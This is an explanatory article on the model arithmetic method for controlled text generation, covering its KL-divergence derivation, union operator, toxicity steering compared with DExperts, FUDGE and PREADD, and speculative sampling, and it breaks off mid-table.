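# Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic (ETH Zurich, ICLR 2024)

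## The problem of controlling what a language model writes

Controlled text generation is the task of making a language model write text that has a chosen attribute, such as formality, a cheerful tone or a given topic, or that lacks one, such as toxicity. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) introduced a framework for this task called model arithmetic. A user writes a formula that adds and subtracts language models and classifiers (programs that estimate how likely a text is to have some attribute), and the software generates text from the formula as if it were one model, so nobody has to train a new language model.

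In the paper's first example, the request is always "Write a one-sentence fairy tale." A model with the added instruction "You are a child." produces a "brave and curious little princess" who rides a unicorn and outwits a dragon. An adult could easily have written this children's story, so the next formula subtracts a model with the instruction "You are an adult.", at a weight of 0.6. The result is a unicorn that "pooped ice cream". Adding a formality classifier yields a baby unicorn named Sparkles with a "beautiful, shimmering mane". The last formula also adds, at a weight of 2, the union of the child model and a model that is "always talking about magic". The union roughly favours words that are likely under either model. In the resulting story, the princess can make ice cream appear "out of thin air".

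These are four single outputs, and the third is obviously formal only by comparison with the second. Still, the example shows the kind of request the authors have in mind, one that asks for a lot of one attribute and a bit less of another. An ordinary prompt offers no way to set a weight like the 0.6 used here.

Jasper Dekoninck, Marc Fischer, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Martin Vechev wrote the paper at ETH Zurich's computer science department. The Swiss State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation funded the work through the SAFEAI grant ("Certified Safe, Fair and Robust Artificial Intelligence"). The researchers posted the first version in November 2023 and presented the paper as a spotlight poster at ICLR 2024, a large machine learning conference. The third version, dated 13 October 2026, corrects the appendix.

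### Tokens, probabilities and distances

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the text so far is "Once upon a time there lived a". The plain model, $M$, gives "princess" a probability of 0.5, "dragon" 0.25 and "unicorn" 0.25. The same model with the child instruction, $M_{\text{child}}$, might give them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. All the numbers in this example are invented. Steering a model during generation means changing these probabilities before sampling the next token.

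Working with logarithms is convenient because adding to a log-probability multiplies the probability. For example, the natural logarithm of 0.25 is about −1.39 and that of 0.5 is about −0.69, so adding about 0.69 doubles the probability. If we double "dragon" in this way, the three numbers become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which no longer sum to 1. The softmax function rescales them to sum to 1. It takes a list of scores, here the adjusted log-probabilities, raises $e$ to the power of each, and divides each result by the total, which gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Softmax accepts any real numbers, so it also turns the raw scores that a model computes internally (its logits) into probabilities. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

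The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between each token's two probabilities, weighted by the probabilities in $P$. In the example, it is about 0.43 from the plain model to the child model and about 0.45 in the other direction, so the order matters. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Model arithmetic defines its output as the distribution that minimises a weighted sum of such divergences.

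Perplexity measures how improbable a finished text is under a model. A token with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, one with probability 1/4 carries two, and one with probability 1/8 carries three. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. Four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 average two bits, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely choices. Researchers use low perplexity as a sign of fluent writing, though strictly it shows only that the text is probable under the measuring model. In the toxicity and sentiment tests of model arithmetic, the measuring model is the plain $M$.

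### What prompts and fine-tuning leave out

The simplest way to give generated text an attribute, such as formality, is to ask for it in the prompt. Dekoninck and colleagues object that natural language is too ambiguous to express how much of the attribute the user wants. A user can ask for "fairly formal" or "very formal" text, but can't know in advance how much the results will differ. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) had met the same difficulty in practice, noting in *PREADD* that when a prompt fails, it is unclear how to strengthen its effect.

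The other objection concerns attributes that the user does not want. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* states that an instruction such as "do not mention cats" may make the model more likely to refer to cats. It cites *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (Jang, Ye and Seo, 2022), which provides only indirect evidence. Jang and colleagues inverted the task in nine datasets, for instance by asking for the incorrect answer to a question. Larger models did worse on the inverted prompts, and the average over original and inverted prompts stayed near 50%, about what one would expect if the models treated the two as the same instruction. The models failed to act on the negation, but the experiment did not test whether naming a topic makes a model more likely to mention it. The closest evidence for that is an anecdote in the paper's introduction about the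 image generator DALL-E 2, which drew a monkey with a banana when told not to.

Pei and colleagues give more direct evidence in PREADD. They put a sentence before each prompt telling OPT-6.7B, which had no instruction training, not to write toxic text. The average toxicity of its continuations, as scored automatically by Perspective API, rose from 0.152 to 0.200 on random prompts and from 0.375 to 0.441 on very toxic ones. A similar sentence against gender stereotypes also increased measured bias. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, had already avoided such prompts, partly because language models of the time handled negation badly and partly because the request itself changes which text is likely to follow. Their example is the phrase "The following text is not racist", which people would rarely put above a text on an unrelated subject such as the weather.

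*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models, some with instruction training and some without, on prompts that forbid a word and then continue with filler text. In most of the models, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the ban than after the longest filler; GPT-OSS-20B was an exception. Recency may explain part of this difference, since a word that has just appeared in a text is often more likely to appear again, whether or not it was banned.

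Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, ran a cleaner test by comparing the same questions with and without a ban on a word. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one-word answers while forbidding the obvious word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. When the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, 5% of answers contained it despite the ban. When the probability was 0.8 or more, 44% did. But the ban raised the word's probability in only 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. Usually it lowered the probability, but in the failures not by enough. So the "may" in the claim about cats is justified. For an instruction-trained model, the main trouble with "do not" seems to be that it is unreliable and the user cannot make it stronger, rather than that it backfires. All this evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Rana does not claim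 that the result holds for all models.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, avoids the ambiguity of prompts but needs examples of exactly the right kind. The examples also determine how strongly the attribute shows. A model trained on very formal letters will write very formal letters, and a user who wants less formality has to train it on different ones. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis later made the strength adjustable in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation Yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*. They fine-tune a model separately towards several domains and then blend the resulting weight changes in any proportion, which shifts the attributes of the output predictably. Their method still needs suitable examples for each fine-tuned model.

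### Steering during generation

Another family of methods adjusts the main model's next-token distribution during generation, without changing the model itself. The methods that model arithmetic builds on differ mainly in where the adjustment comes from.

*DExperts* (Liu et al., 2021) steers a language model with two fine-tuned models, an "expert" trained on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. At each step, it subtracts the anti-expert's token scores from the expert's, multiplies the difference by a chosen strength, and adds the result to the main model's scores. This favors tokens that are more likely under the expert than under the anti-expert. The two models can be much smaller than the one they steer, and the method does not need access to the main model's internals. It also worked on GPT-3 Ada through an API that returned only the 100 most likely tokens.

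*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. At each step, the classifier rates the 200 most likely next tokens, and the method multiplies each token's probability by its rating. Suppose the fairy tale has a 0.8 chance of turning out formal if the next token is "dragon", and 0.4 if it is "princess" or "unicorn". After multiplying and rescaling, the probability of "dragon" rises from 0.25 to 0.4, while those of the other two fall from 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.4 and 0.2. Because the classifier predicts whether the finished text will be formal, the method can favour a token that is not itself formal but tends to lead to formal text.

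The remaining methods need no trained helper, only a second prompt for the same model. SelfDebias, from Schick and colleagues, avoids negation by prompting for the unwanted text. It runs the model once as usual and once with an introduction such as "The following text contains a threat". It then lowers the probability of only the words that the introduction made more likely, using a larger factor for words whose probability rose more. All other words keep their relative probabilities.

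PREADD also compares two runs, but shifts the whole distribution. For each token, it calculates how much the added prompt changes the log-probability, multiplies that change by a strength, and adds the result to the original log-probability. In the toy example, the child instruction raises "unicorn" from 0.25 to 0.7. A strength of 1 reproduces this, a strength of 2 raises "unicorn" to about 0.94, and a strength of −1 lowers it to about 0.05. For toxicity, Pei and colleagues wrote a prompt that encourages toxic text and set the strength to −1. Beyond a strength of about 2.5 in either direction, the output tends to degenerate because nonsensical tokens gain too much probability.

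*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) adapted classifier-free guidance from image generation to language models. The method is based on the same calculation. Its main use is to make a model's output follow the prompt more closely, by comparing the output with and without the prompt and exaggerating the difference. A user can also replace the empty prompt with a "negative prompt" that describes what the output should move away from.

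So a user who wanted a dial already had several. What bothered Dekoninck and colleagues was that the number on the dial had no clear meaning. Many of these methods take their justification from Bayes' rule, which in this setting reads

$$P(\text{text}\mid a)\;\propto\;P(a\mid\text{text})\,P(\text{text}).$$

Bayes' rule says that the probability of a text, given that it has attribute $a$, is proportional to its ordinary probability times the probability that it has the attribute. The rule has no setting for how strongly to apply the attribute, so researchers add one by raising $P(a\mid\text{text})$ to a power $\lambda$. The result no longer follows Bayes' rule unless $\lambda$ is 1. To avoid formality in the toy example, Bayes' rule would multiply the probability of "princess" by 0.6 and that of "dragon" by 0.2, the chances that the tale turns out not formal, which favours "princess" by three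 to one. Setting $\lambda$ to −1 divides them by 0.4 and 0.8 instead, which favours "princess" by two to one. Yang and Klein call it trivial to add a strength setting to FUDGE, but leave it out because it would depart from their derivation.

The lack of a theory does not by itself make the methods work any worse. Liu and colleagues chose a strength of 2.0 by looking at how toxicity and fluency traded off, and it worked well. A theory matters more when someone wants several attributes at once, each with its own weight, as in the fairy tale. The paper exaggerates a little when it says that earlier methods offer no natural way to combine attributes. Yang and Klein combined three classifiers, one each for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence, to complete Shakespeare's couplets. But they gave all three the same weight and had to assume that the three properties were independent.

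The paper also criticises earlier methods for needing special training data. This is a minor obstacle for toxicity. Liu and colleagues used about 160,000 toxic comments, but found that about 650 comments and three minutes of training on one graphics processor were enough to reduce toxicity to about the level of their strongest competitor. The obstacle is greater for subtler attributes. When Pei and colleagues trained a FUDGE classifier on 792 sentences to recognise gender stereotypes, it left the model's bias unchanged.

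Steering without a trained helper still takes extra computation, since the second prompt requires a second run of a large model for every token. Sanchez and colleagues report that classifier-free guidance almost doubles the computation. The last fairy-tale formula involves three differently prompted models and a classifier, so a method that encourages people to write such formulas also needs an efficient way to run them.

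## How a formula becomes a next-token distribution

A formula in model arithmetic describes a compromise between several distributions. Each language model in it supplies a next-token distribution $Q_i$ and has a weight $\lambda_i$. The output is the distribution $P$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q_i)$$

A positive weight penalises distance from $Q_i$ and so pulls $P$ towards that model. A negative weight rewards distance and pushes $P$ away. The problem has an exact solution, so the software never has to search for $P$:

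$$P(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{\Lambda}\sum_i \lambda_i \log Q_i(x)\Big),\qquad \Lambda=\sum_i\lambda_i$$

For each token, this takes the weighted average of the models' log-probabilities, and softmax then rescales the results. Since adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, $P$ is also the product of the $Q_i$, each raised to the power $\lambda_i/\Lambda$, after rescaling. These exponents are the models' effective weights. They add up to 1 and can differ a lot from the coefficients in the formula. For example, $2M$ gives $M$ an effective weight of 1, so it describes the same distribution as $M$.

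The proof is short. Write every divergence as a sum over tokens and collect the terms that belong to the same token:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q_i)=\Lambda\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{\prod_i Q_i(x)^{\lambda_i/\Lambda}}$$

Up to a constant, the sum on the right is a KL divergence from $P$ to the product in the denominator. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the minimizing $P$ is proportional to that product.

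This works only if $\Lambda$ is positive. If $\Lambda$ is negative, minimising the sum means maximising a divergence, which Dekoninck and colleagues reject as meaningless without further constraints. If $\Lambda$ is zero, the terms containing $\log P$ cancel, and the minimum generally puts all the probability on a single token. So $M - M_{\text{toxic}}$ is unusable, and in $M - \lambda M_{\text{toxic}}$ the strength $\lambda$ must stay below 1.

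The solution also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same objective and considers other measures of distance. With the KL divergence reversed, so that it runs from $Q_i$ to $P$, the solution is the plain average of the probabilities. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.001. The plain average is about 0.25, but the geometric mean, which model arithmetic uses for $Q_1+Q_2$, is about 0.02 before rescaling. Positive sums in model arithmetic therefore favour tokens to which every model assigns a reasonably high probability.

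### The conditions, and their correction

Some operators need weights that differ from token to token, so the full theorem replaces each $\lambda_i$ with a function $f_i(x)$. The proof still works if these weights add up to the same positive number for every token. If the total varied, $\Lambda$ would depend on the token and could not be factored out of the sum.

The inputs must also cover the same set of tokens and give each one a nonzero probability. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and a negative weight turns that into plus infinity, so a token with zero probability under $M_{\text{toxic}}$ would take all the probability in the result. Softmax never produces an exact zero in theory, but the common practice of removing unlikely tokens before sampling does. In DExperts, Liu and colleagues remove tokens only from the main model's distribution, which has a positive weight, so those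 tokens keep a probability of zero.

The third version of the paper corrects the statement of these conditions. It requires a common token set and non-zero probabilities, and it gives a repair for formulas whose weights add up unevenly, which is to replace the weight of the first model with

$$f_1'(x)=c-\sum_{i\ge 2}f_i(x)$$

where $c$ is the same for every token at a given point in the text. Dekoninck and colleagues call the equal-sum condition "quite mild" because this repair exists. That seems generous. Suppose a user gives $Q_1$ a weight of 1 everywhere and $Q_2$ a weight of 0.5 on formal words only. With $c=1$, the repair lowers the weight of $Q_1$ to 0.5 on formal words. The result is well defined, but it solves a different problem from the one the user wrote down. In practice this hardly matters, because the paper's own operators all satisfy the condition without repair.

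### Classifier terms

A classifier rates a whole text rather than giving a distribution over next tokens, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. A user of a formality classifier $C$ wants the tokens drawn from $P$ to lead to high ratings. Dekoninck and colleagues express this as minimising the expected cross-entropy, $-\sum_x P(x)\log C(x)$, where $C(x)$ is the rating of the text so far with token $x$ added.

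To fit this into the framework, they rescale the ratings so that they sum to 1 over the vocabulary and call the result $Q_C$. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q_C)$ contains the cross-entropy, but it also contains $\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$, which has nothing to do with formality and rewards $P$ for being spread out. The divergence from $P$ to the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability, contains the same unwanted sum plus a constant. Subtracting it leaves only the cross-entropy and constants:

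$$\lambda C\quad\text{stands for}\quad\lambda\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q_C)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|U)\big)$$

The weights of these two divergences are $\lambda$ and $-\lambda$, so a classifier term adds nothing to $\Lambda$. A formula can't consist only of classifier terms, since $\Lambda$ would then be zero, but a classifier's coefficient can be any size and either sign. For example, the paper uses $M_{\text{gpt2}}-4C$, where $C$ detects text written by GPT-2, to make the output look more human. A second language model couldn't have a coefficient of −4 in this formula, because $\Lambda$ would be negative.

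Computing the classifier term exactly would require running the classifier once for every token in the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of times per step. Dekoninck and colleagues run it only on the $k$ most likely tokens under one of the language models. They give every other token the classifier's score for the text so far. Unlikely tokens can therefore still be chosen, whereas FUDGE considers only its 200 candidates.

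### Union and intersection

A weighted sum struggles to bring in words that one model finds very unlikely, as the example of 0.5 and 0.001 shows. The union operator deals with this by listening to only one model for each token. It gives $Q_1$ a weight of 1 on the tokens where $Q_1$ is larger and 0 elsewhere, and gives $Q_2$ the opposite weights. These weights sum to 1 for every token, so the theorem applies, and the solution is the larger of the two probabilities, rescaled:

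$$\mathrm{union}(Q_1,Q_2)\;\propto\;\max\big(Q_1(x),Q_2(x)\big)$$

Swapping the weights gives the smaller of the two probabilities, which Dekoninck and colleagues define as the intersection. Chan and colleagues instead obtain the maximum and minimum as the two extremes of a family of averages that includes the arithmetic and geometric means.

The paper illustrates the union with the question "What is a UFO?" and two prompts, "You are an alien." and "You are a human." A single prompt that asks for both produces an answer from an alien who travels through space with a pet called Gleeb. The sum of the two models sounds mostly human. In the union's output, the speaker greets a "fellow human" and then mentions "my fellow beings from Earth-2294387523498". This is only one sample, but it fairly illustrates the expected effect of taking the maximum, which is that at each step a word needs a high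 probability from only one of the models.

### Earlier methods as formulas

DExperts becomes $M+\lambda(m_{+}-m_{-})$, where $m_{+}$ is the small expert and $m_{-}$ the anti-expert. Liu and colleagues add raw scores rather than log-probabilities, but each model's raw scores differ from its log-probabilities only by a constant, which softmax removes. The weights sum to 1 for any $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ in the formula equals the strength that Liu and colleagues set.

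Liu and colleagues also tried DExperts with the main model in place of the expert. This amounts to subtracting a toxic model from $M$, as PREADD does with a toxic prompt. It still reduced toxicity more than earlier methods, but the output's perplexity was 52, compared with 32 with the large expert and anti-expert. They attribute the higher perplexity to a weaker contrast. A model trained on toxic comments also differs from $M$ in ways unrelated to toxicity, because online comments are unlike ordinary web text. An expert trained on harmless comments cancels much of that difference.

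FUDGE is simply $M+C$. The weights again sum to 1, so each token's probability is multiplied by its rating, as in Bayes' rule.

For PREADD and classifier-free guidance, Dekoninck and colleagues give the formula $M+\lambda M_a$, where $M_a$ is the model with an added prompt. A $\lambda$ between −1 and 0 steers away from the prompt, and a positive $\lambda$ steers partway towards it. The formula does not cover exaggerating the prompt's effect, because for any positive $\lambda$ the effective weight of $M_a$ is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is less than 1. Pei and colleagues steered sentiment with a strength of 2, which corresponds to $2M_a-M$. Model arithmetic can express this, but not with positive coefficients on both models.

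### A three-token example

Suppose a model is replying to a rude message and has only three possible next tokens. The numbers for $M$ and $M_{\text{toxic}}$ are invented.

| Distribution | "thanks" | "well" | "idiot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| $M_{\text{toxic}}$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| $M-0.6M_{\text{toxic}}$ | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| $M-0.96\,\mathrm{union}(M_{\text{toxic}},M)$ | 0.625 | 0.375 | almost 0 |

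In $M-0.6M_{\text{toxic}}$, the weights sum to 0.4. Dividing by 0.4 gives effective weights of 2.5 and −1.5, so the score of "thanks" before rescaling is $0.5^{2.5}\times 0.2^{-1.5}\approx 1.98$. "Well" scores 0.3 and "idiot" about 0.05. After rescaling, the insult nearly disappears, but "well" also falls from 0.3 to 0.13, although the toxic prompt did not change its probability. It falls because "thanks", which is less likely under the toxic prompt, receives a large boost.

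The union formula leaves the balance between the acceptable tokens alone. They start at 5 to 3 and end at 5 to 3. Dekoninck and colleagues point out this property, and its size follows from the theorem. What comes next is a derivation, not a formula from the paper. The weights sum to $1-\lambda$. For a token that is at least as likely under $M$, the union is just $M$, so the score is

$$\frac{\log M-\lambda\log M}{1-\lambda}=\log M$$

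and nothing changes before rescaling. For a token that is more likely under $M_{\text{toxic}}$, the score is

$$\frac{\log M-\lambda\log M_{\text{toxic}}}{1-\lambda}=\log M+\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\log\frac{M}{M_{\text{toxic}}}$$

so the formula multiplies its probability by $(M/M_{\text{toxic}})^{\lambda/(1-\lambda)}$. The linear formula applies the same factor to every token, which is why it boosts "thanks". The union formula applies it only where it lowers the probability. This selectivity has a precedent in SelfDebias.

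At a strength of 0.96, the exponent is 24 and the factor for "idiot" is $0.4^{24}$, or about 3 in 10 billion, which nearly bans the word. For a token that is twice as likely under $M_{\text{toxic}}$ as under $M$, the factor is about 1 in 17 million. Even for a token that is only 10% more likely, the factor is about a tenth. At a strength of 0.99, the exponent is 99 and that token's factor falls below 1 in 10,000.

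A toxic prompt probably also makes many harmless words, such as "you", slightly more likely, and the formula suppresses those too. It can't suppress every token, because both distributions sum to 1 and so $M_{\text{toxic}}$ can't exceed $M$ for all of them. But the tokens it doesn't suppress may have low probability under $M$.

### How intuitive are the strengths?

Dekoninck and colleagues present model arithmetic as an intuitive way to combine models. Their theorem gives the strengths a clear meaning, since each $\lambda$ weights the distance from a model, but users may still find it hard to predict the effect of a given number. The table below gives the exponent $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ for the subtracted strengths in the paper and for the settings of earlier methods.

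| $\lambda$ | Exponent | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Pei and colleagues' own setting for toxicity |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | PREADD as Dekoninck and colleagues ran it on larger models |
| 0.67 | 2 | DExperts without an expert |
| 0.71 | 2.5 | Point beyond which PREADD's output tends to degenerate |
| 0.9 | 9 | Union formula on GPT-2 models |
| 0.96 | 24 | Union formula on larger models |
| 0.99 | 99 | Strongest union formula |

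The scale is uneven. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the exponent by 50%, while going from 0.96 to 0.99 quadruples it. The table also shows that the PREADD baseline in the paper's main toxicity test is stronger than the version Pei and colleagues used.

Classifier coefficients are even easier to misread, because a small coefficient can have a much larger effective weight. The paper's best toxicity formula for Llama-2-13b ends in $+\,0.01C$, and a similar formula ends in $+\,0.04C$, but the classifier's effective weight in both is 1, the same as in FUDGE. The rest of the $0.04C$ formula is $M-0.96\,\mathrm{union}(M_{\text{toxic}},M)$, whose weights sum to 0.04, and dividing the classifier's coefficient by that sum gives 1. The $0.01C$ formula has a union strength of 0.99, so its other weights sum to 0.01 and the division again gives 1.

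A term's effective weight also changes when a user edits another part of the formula. In the fairy tale, $M_{\text{child}}-0.6M_{\text{adult}}$ subtracts the adult model with an effective weight of 1.5. Adding the union of the child and magic models at a weight of 2 raises the total weight from 0.4 to 2.4, so the adult model's effective weight falls to 0.25. A user who adds this term to get more magic therefore also reduces the push away from adult language to a sixth of its earlier strength, even though the adult model's coefficient is still 0.6.

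In another of the paper's examples, the request is for a pancake recipe. On its own, a model with the prompt "You are an angry chef" begins its answer by calling the reader a "puny mortal". The formula $M+2M_{\text{angry chef}}$ gives a milder result despite the coefficient of 2, because its effective weights are one third and two thirds. Its answer calmly mentions "making pancakes for decades".

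All of this is consistent with the experiment that Dekoninck and colleagues offer in support of their claim, in which most attributes increased smoothly and almost linearly with strength. They plotted the attributes against effective weights, meaning each coefficient divided by the sum of the coefficients, so the experiment is evidence that effective weights behave intuitively. A user who types raw coefficients has to do the division first to get those weights.

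### One token at a time

The theorem gives the best compromise between the models for the next token, given the text so far. This is not the same as the best compromise over whole texts, because a token with high probability under both models may lead to a point where their predictions are completely different.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two models complete the phrases "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Both give "Carl" and "a" a probability of 0.5 each. After "Carl", both give "Sagan" a probability of nearly 1. After "a", the physicist model gives "theorist" 0.98 and "novelist" 0.02, and the author model gives the reverse. Adding the models token by token makes "Carl" and "a" equally likely, and makes "theorist" and "novelist" equally likely after "a". "Carl Sagan" therefore gets 0.5, while "a theorist" and "a novelist" get 0.25 each.

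The two models can instead be combined over whole answers. "Carl Sagan" has a probability of 0.5 under both models, so its geometric mean is 0.5. "A theorist" and "a novelist" each have 0.49 under one model and 0.01 under the other, so their geometric means are 0.07. After rescaling, "Carl Sagan" has 0.78 and the others have 0.11 each. The token-by-token method went wrong because neither distribution for the first word showed that "a" would lead to an answer that was likely under only one model, and rescaling at the next step then hid the disagreement.

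Chan and colleagues ran this test with GPT-2. They generated 200 completions and scored each one both as a whole text and token by token. They multiplied the two models' probabilities, which produces a wider gap between the methods than taking a geometric mean. Token-by-token scoring gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." They then compared the scores with the probabilities from a prompt that asked for both at once, "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for whole-text scores and 0.090 for token-by-token scores. The test used one pair of prompts on a small, old model, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not the usual size of the gap.

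A classifier can close part of the gap if it predicts whether the finished text will have the attribute, as the one Yang and Klein trained for FUDGE does. If its predictions were exact, $M+C$ would equal the distribution of $M$ restricted to texts with the attribute. One of their couplets needed a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables, the model could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth. An ordinary classifier judges only the words already written, so it doesn't give this guidance.

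For combinations of language models, Chan and colleagues propose sequential Monte Carlo, which extends several partial texts in parallel. After each token, it reweights each partial text by how well the text so far fits the combined models. When a few texts hold most of the weight, it draws a new set in proportion to the weights, which duplicates promising texts and drops poor ones. The output approaches the true whole-text distribution as the number of partial texts grows.

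Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic tested the approximation with ten partial texts on tasks with checkable answers, such as database queries and school mathematics. For products and minimums, a closer approximation was mostly associated with higher accuracy. For maximums, the counterpart of the union operator, the relationship was weak and mostly negative.

Their experiments measured correctness rather than style or toxicity and used only positive weights, so they do not show how much model arithmetic loses by working token by token. Subtraction may be harder to extend to whole texts. The next-token scores in $M-0.6M_{\text{toxic}}$ always have a finite total because the vocabulary is finite. But there are infinitely many possible texts, so the total over all of them could be infinite, and then no whole-text distribution would exist. The remedy also takes a lot of computation,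 since every model in the formula has to process each partial text.

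## Generating text from several models: speculative sampling and the software library

The obvious way to generate text from a formula is to run every language model in it once for each new token, so a formula with four models needs four model calls per token. When Dekoninck and colleagues timed this on Llama-2-13b-Chat, one model took 24.9 milliseconds per token and four took 97.0. They reduce this time with speculative sampling, which Charlie Chen and colleagues described in 2023 as a way to speed up a single large model.

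### Drafting and checking

A language model generates text slowly because it has to finish each token before it can start the next. Checking existing text is much faster. A single call on several tokens returns the next-token distribution after each of them, and usually takes little longer than a call for one token. In speculative sampling, a faster method drafts a few tokens and the slower model then checks them all in one call.

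Call the cheap distribution $P_1$ and the intended one $P_2$. The procedure draws a draft token $x$ from $P_1$ and accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{P_2(x)}{P_1(x)}\right).$$

If it rejects $x$, it also discards every token drafted after $x$, because those continued a text that no longer exists. It then draws a replacement for $x$ from the positive part of the difference between the two distributions:

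$$P_2'(x)=\frac{\max(P_2(x)-P_1(x),\,0)}{\sum_y\max(P_2(y)-P_1(y),\,0)}$$

In the earlier invented example of a reply to a rude message, suppose $M$ drafts the tokens and $M-0.6M_{\text{toxic}}$ is the intended distribution. The probabilities of "thanks", "well" and "idiot" are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under $M$, and 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02 under the formula. A draft of "thanks" always passes, "well" passes 43% of the time (0.13/0.3) and "idiot" passes 10% of the time. Every rejected draft is replaced with "thanks", the only token the formula makes more likely. Rejections happen 35% of the time, so "thanks" ends up with a probability of 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85, as intended.

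The same bookkeeping works for any two distributions. A poor draft therefore wastes time but doesn't change the distribution of the final text, and users don't have to trade quality for speed. How much time it wastes depends on the average probability of acceptance:

$$a=\sum_x\min\big(P_1(x),P_2(x)\big)=1-\tfrac12\sum_x|P_1(x)-P_2(x)|$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.5 + 0.13 + 0.02 = 0.65.

### Checking against one term after another

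Ordinary speculative sampling needs a second, smaller model to draft tokens, but any part of a formula that defines a distribution can draft for the whole formula. For $M+0.5M_{\text{formal}}+0.5M_{\text{sports}}$, the software can draft tokens from $M$ alone, check them against $M+0.5M_{\text{formal}}$, and then check the accepted tokens and any replacements against the full formula.

This chain is still exact. After the first check, the tokens follow the distribution of $M+0.5M_{\text{formal}}$, so they are valid drafts for the second check. After the second check, they follow the distribution of the full formula. Dekoninck and colleagues prove the general case by repeating this step for each term in the formula.

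Each term has a speculative factor, the number of tokens that the software drafts before it computes that term. Suppose the three terms above have factors of 1, 2 and 4. The software then runs $M$ for every token, $M_{\text{formal}}$ after every two and $M_{\text{sports}}$ after every four. If every drafted token is accepted, four tokens take 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 model calls instead of 12. One term must have a factor of 1, because otherwise the first drafts would come from the uniform distribution.

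The algorithm doesn't require the terms to take turns in a fixed order. The software keeps a table of each term's scores at each position. When a term is due, the software runs it on all the tokens that term has not yet scored, then checks each token in order by comparing the formula without the term to the formula with it. At the first rejection, the software cuts the text and the table back to that point. If every token passes, it draws one more token from the scores available at the next position, and the other terms check that token later.

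Classifier terms can't be used in speculative sampling, and their factor is always 1. This is probably because a classifier gives one rating per text, whereas a language model gives a whole distribution at every position. If the software rates the 50 most likely candidates for each token, four tokens need 200 ratings whether it computes them one position at a time or all together at the end. Delaying the classifier would therefore save no ratings, and it would make the drafts worse.

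### How far ahead to draft

A larger factor means fewer calls to the postponed model, but also more discarded drafts. For two terms, let $C_1$ be the cost of a call to the one that drafts, $C_2$ the cost of a call to the postponed one, and $s$ the postponed term's factor. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate the cost per token as

$$\frac{C_2+sC_1}{1+a+\dots+a^{s-1}}=(1-a)\,\frac{C_2+sC_1}{1-a^{s}}.$$

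The numerator is the compute used in one round, for $s$ drafting calls and one checking call. The denominator is the expected number of tokens the round adds. The first position always yields a token, either the draft or its replacement. The second yields one only if the first draft passed, which happens with probability $a$, and so on.

If both calls cost the same, the formula gives these numbers of calls per token:

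| Speculative factor | Acceptance 0.9 | Acceptance 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 1.47 | 2.38 |
| 8 | 1.58 | 3.25 |

At an acceptance of 0.9, the best factor is 4, which saves just over a quarter of the calls. At 0.65, the value from the rude-message example, the best factor is 2 and saves only 9%. A factor of 4 at that acceptance would be slower than no drafting. No factor saves any calls when acceptance is below one half.

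The paper's procedure measures the acceptance probability on ten sample texts and picks the factor with the lowest estimated computation. For longer formulas, it treats each term separately and assumes that its acceptance doesn't depend on which other terms have already run. It also assumes that every call takes the same amount of computation, which isn't quite true when a model stores earlier results. Dekoninck and colleagues say the approximation works well in practice.

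### Measured speed

The speed test ran Llama-2-13b-Chat on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor, with tasks from the instruction dataset Alpaca. Besides the drafting described above, it used a tiny autocompletion model that predicts the most likely next token from the previous one alone. Another operator, "supersede", makes this possible by using the output of one model until the software has computed the output of a second. With a small and a large language model, the operator reproduces ordinary speculative sampling.

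| Formula | Calls per token, plain | Calls per token, speculative | Time per token, plain | Time per token, speculative |
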